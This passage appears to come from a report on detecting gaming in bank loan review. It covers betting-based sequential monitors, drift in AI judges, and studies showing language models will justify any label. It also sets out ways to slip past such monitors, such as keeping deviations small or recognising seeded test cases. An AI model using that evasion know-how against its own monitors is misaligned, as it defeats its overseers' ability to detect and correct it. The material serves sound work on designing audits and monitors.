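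In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted people's explanations for their labels by type of reasoning and found that people sometimes gave similar reasons for different labels. Individuals also had lasting habits. One based 44% of explanations on something the text didn't mention, while another relied on background knowledge for 30%. An officer who always gives the same kind of reason may therefore just think that way.

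Plausible reasons are also easy to produce, because a language model can write a persuasive paragraph for any rating. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) asked four language models to explain every label they could reasonably justify. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair of sentences, whereas the human annotators had explained 1.76 on average. The models also rated their explanations more highly when they saw each one alone than when they saw it alongside the alternatives. A bank that asks for reasons should therefore have reviewers compare the case for each rating side by side, and should ask for facts that someone can verify, such as a signed contract.

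### Watching a rate continuously

A manager who tests a rate every day risks a false alarm each time. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation of an AI judge that had not changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this problem with a method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a checker is no longer behaving normally. After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by

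(probability of the decision under the suspected behaviour) / (probability under normal behaviour).

If the checker is behaving normally, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The manager can check the amount after every case and raise the alarm at $20 without increasing that risk.

Suppose a checker normally overrides 2% of clear cases and the manager suspects a rise to 5.33%. Each override multiplies the money by 5.33/2, or about 2.67, and each approval multiplies it by 94.67/98, or about 0.966. If the suspicion is right, the formula in Gauthier and colleagues gives an upper limit of about 200 clear cases, on average, before the alarm. The bank's checkers together handle that many in about a week. To monitor 20 checkers separately with the same overall risk of a false alarm, the manager would have to raise the threshold to $400. The limit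 would then be about 360 cases for each checker, or eight months' work.

Unlike the earlier figure of 500 cases, this calculation assumes that the bank knows the normal rate exactly. It also assumes that the clear cases stay as easy as they were. If they become harder, honest checkers may override more of them and set off the alarm. When the manager doesn't know what behaviour to suspect, Gauthier and colleagues recommend averaging over several possibilities. In their simulations, a deviation half as large took about four times as long to detect.

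Another version of the method tests whether the parties are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by acting differently. It needs no description of normal behaviour, but the investigator has to know what each party would have earned from the actions it didn't take. It also assumes that behaviour follows the same pattern in every round, independently of earlier rounds. But parties can be in equilibrium without being honest. In Kartik's model of routine inflation, every loan officer exaggerates and none could do better by stopping, so the test would not detect the exaggeration. It could also flag an honest officer who passed up a profitable lie.

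Li applied the betting method to frozen cases with human labels to tell whether an AI judge or the system it scores had changed. The judge rescored one of 200 frozen cases for every five new ones. When Li made the judge harsher, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on one dataset. With only 50 frozen cases, and one rescored for every 20 new ones, it wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs, because the harsher scores on new cases triggered an alarm before the frozen cases provided enough evidence that the judge had changed. A bank would also need to replace frozen cases whose labels are no longer valid because they depend on an old rule.

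### From a flag to an audit

If gaming is rare, even a good test will flag many honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 makers game, and a test flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest makers. It flags 40 who game and about 48 who don't, so only about 46% of those flagged are gaming. If the bank punished everyone flagged, it would punish more honest makers than dishonest ones.

The same test is useful for choosing whom to audit. The 88 flagged makers include 40 who are gaming, whereas 88 picked at random would include four or five. If the flagged makers were given a second, equally accurate test, 93% of those it also flagged would be gaming, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Comparing declared incomes with payslips might meet that condition, but another analysis of the same override figures wouldn't.

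People who know about the tests can also game them. A checker can keep an override out of the count by returning the file informally until the maker changes the proposal. A maker can describe clear files as ambiguous, or keep inflated figures away from cut-offs and deadlines. Checkers who recognise seeded or frozen cases can take special care with them, which is a reason to keep the set secret and replace it gradually. Colleagues can swap files after random assignment, and a re-review is not blind if the file contains the checker's notes.

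The betting method can miss a small rise in the override rate. In the example, about 28 approvals cancel out one override, so a checker who overrode 3% of clear cases instead of 2% would have a better than even chance of never setting off the alarm. Averaging over several suspected rates, including ones close to 2%, would make the alarm harder to avoid.

An audit can examine evidence that a statistical test can't, such as original documents, earlier versions of a file and the officer's explanation. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use accusations of gaming to harm others, and that some people are less able than others to answer them. They suggest a trial period in which investigators can see a test's results but don't act on them, while existing audits continue. The bank could then compare the test's flags with its auditors' findings before using the flags to decide whose files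 to open.
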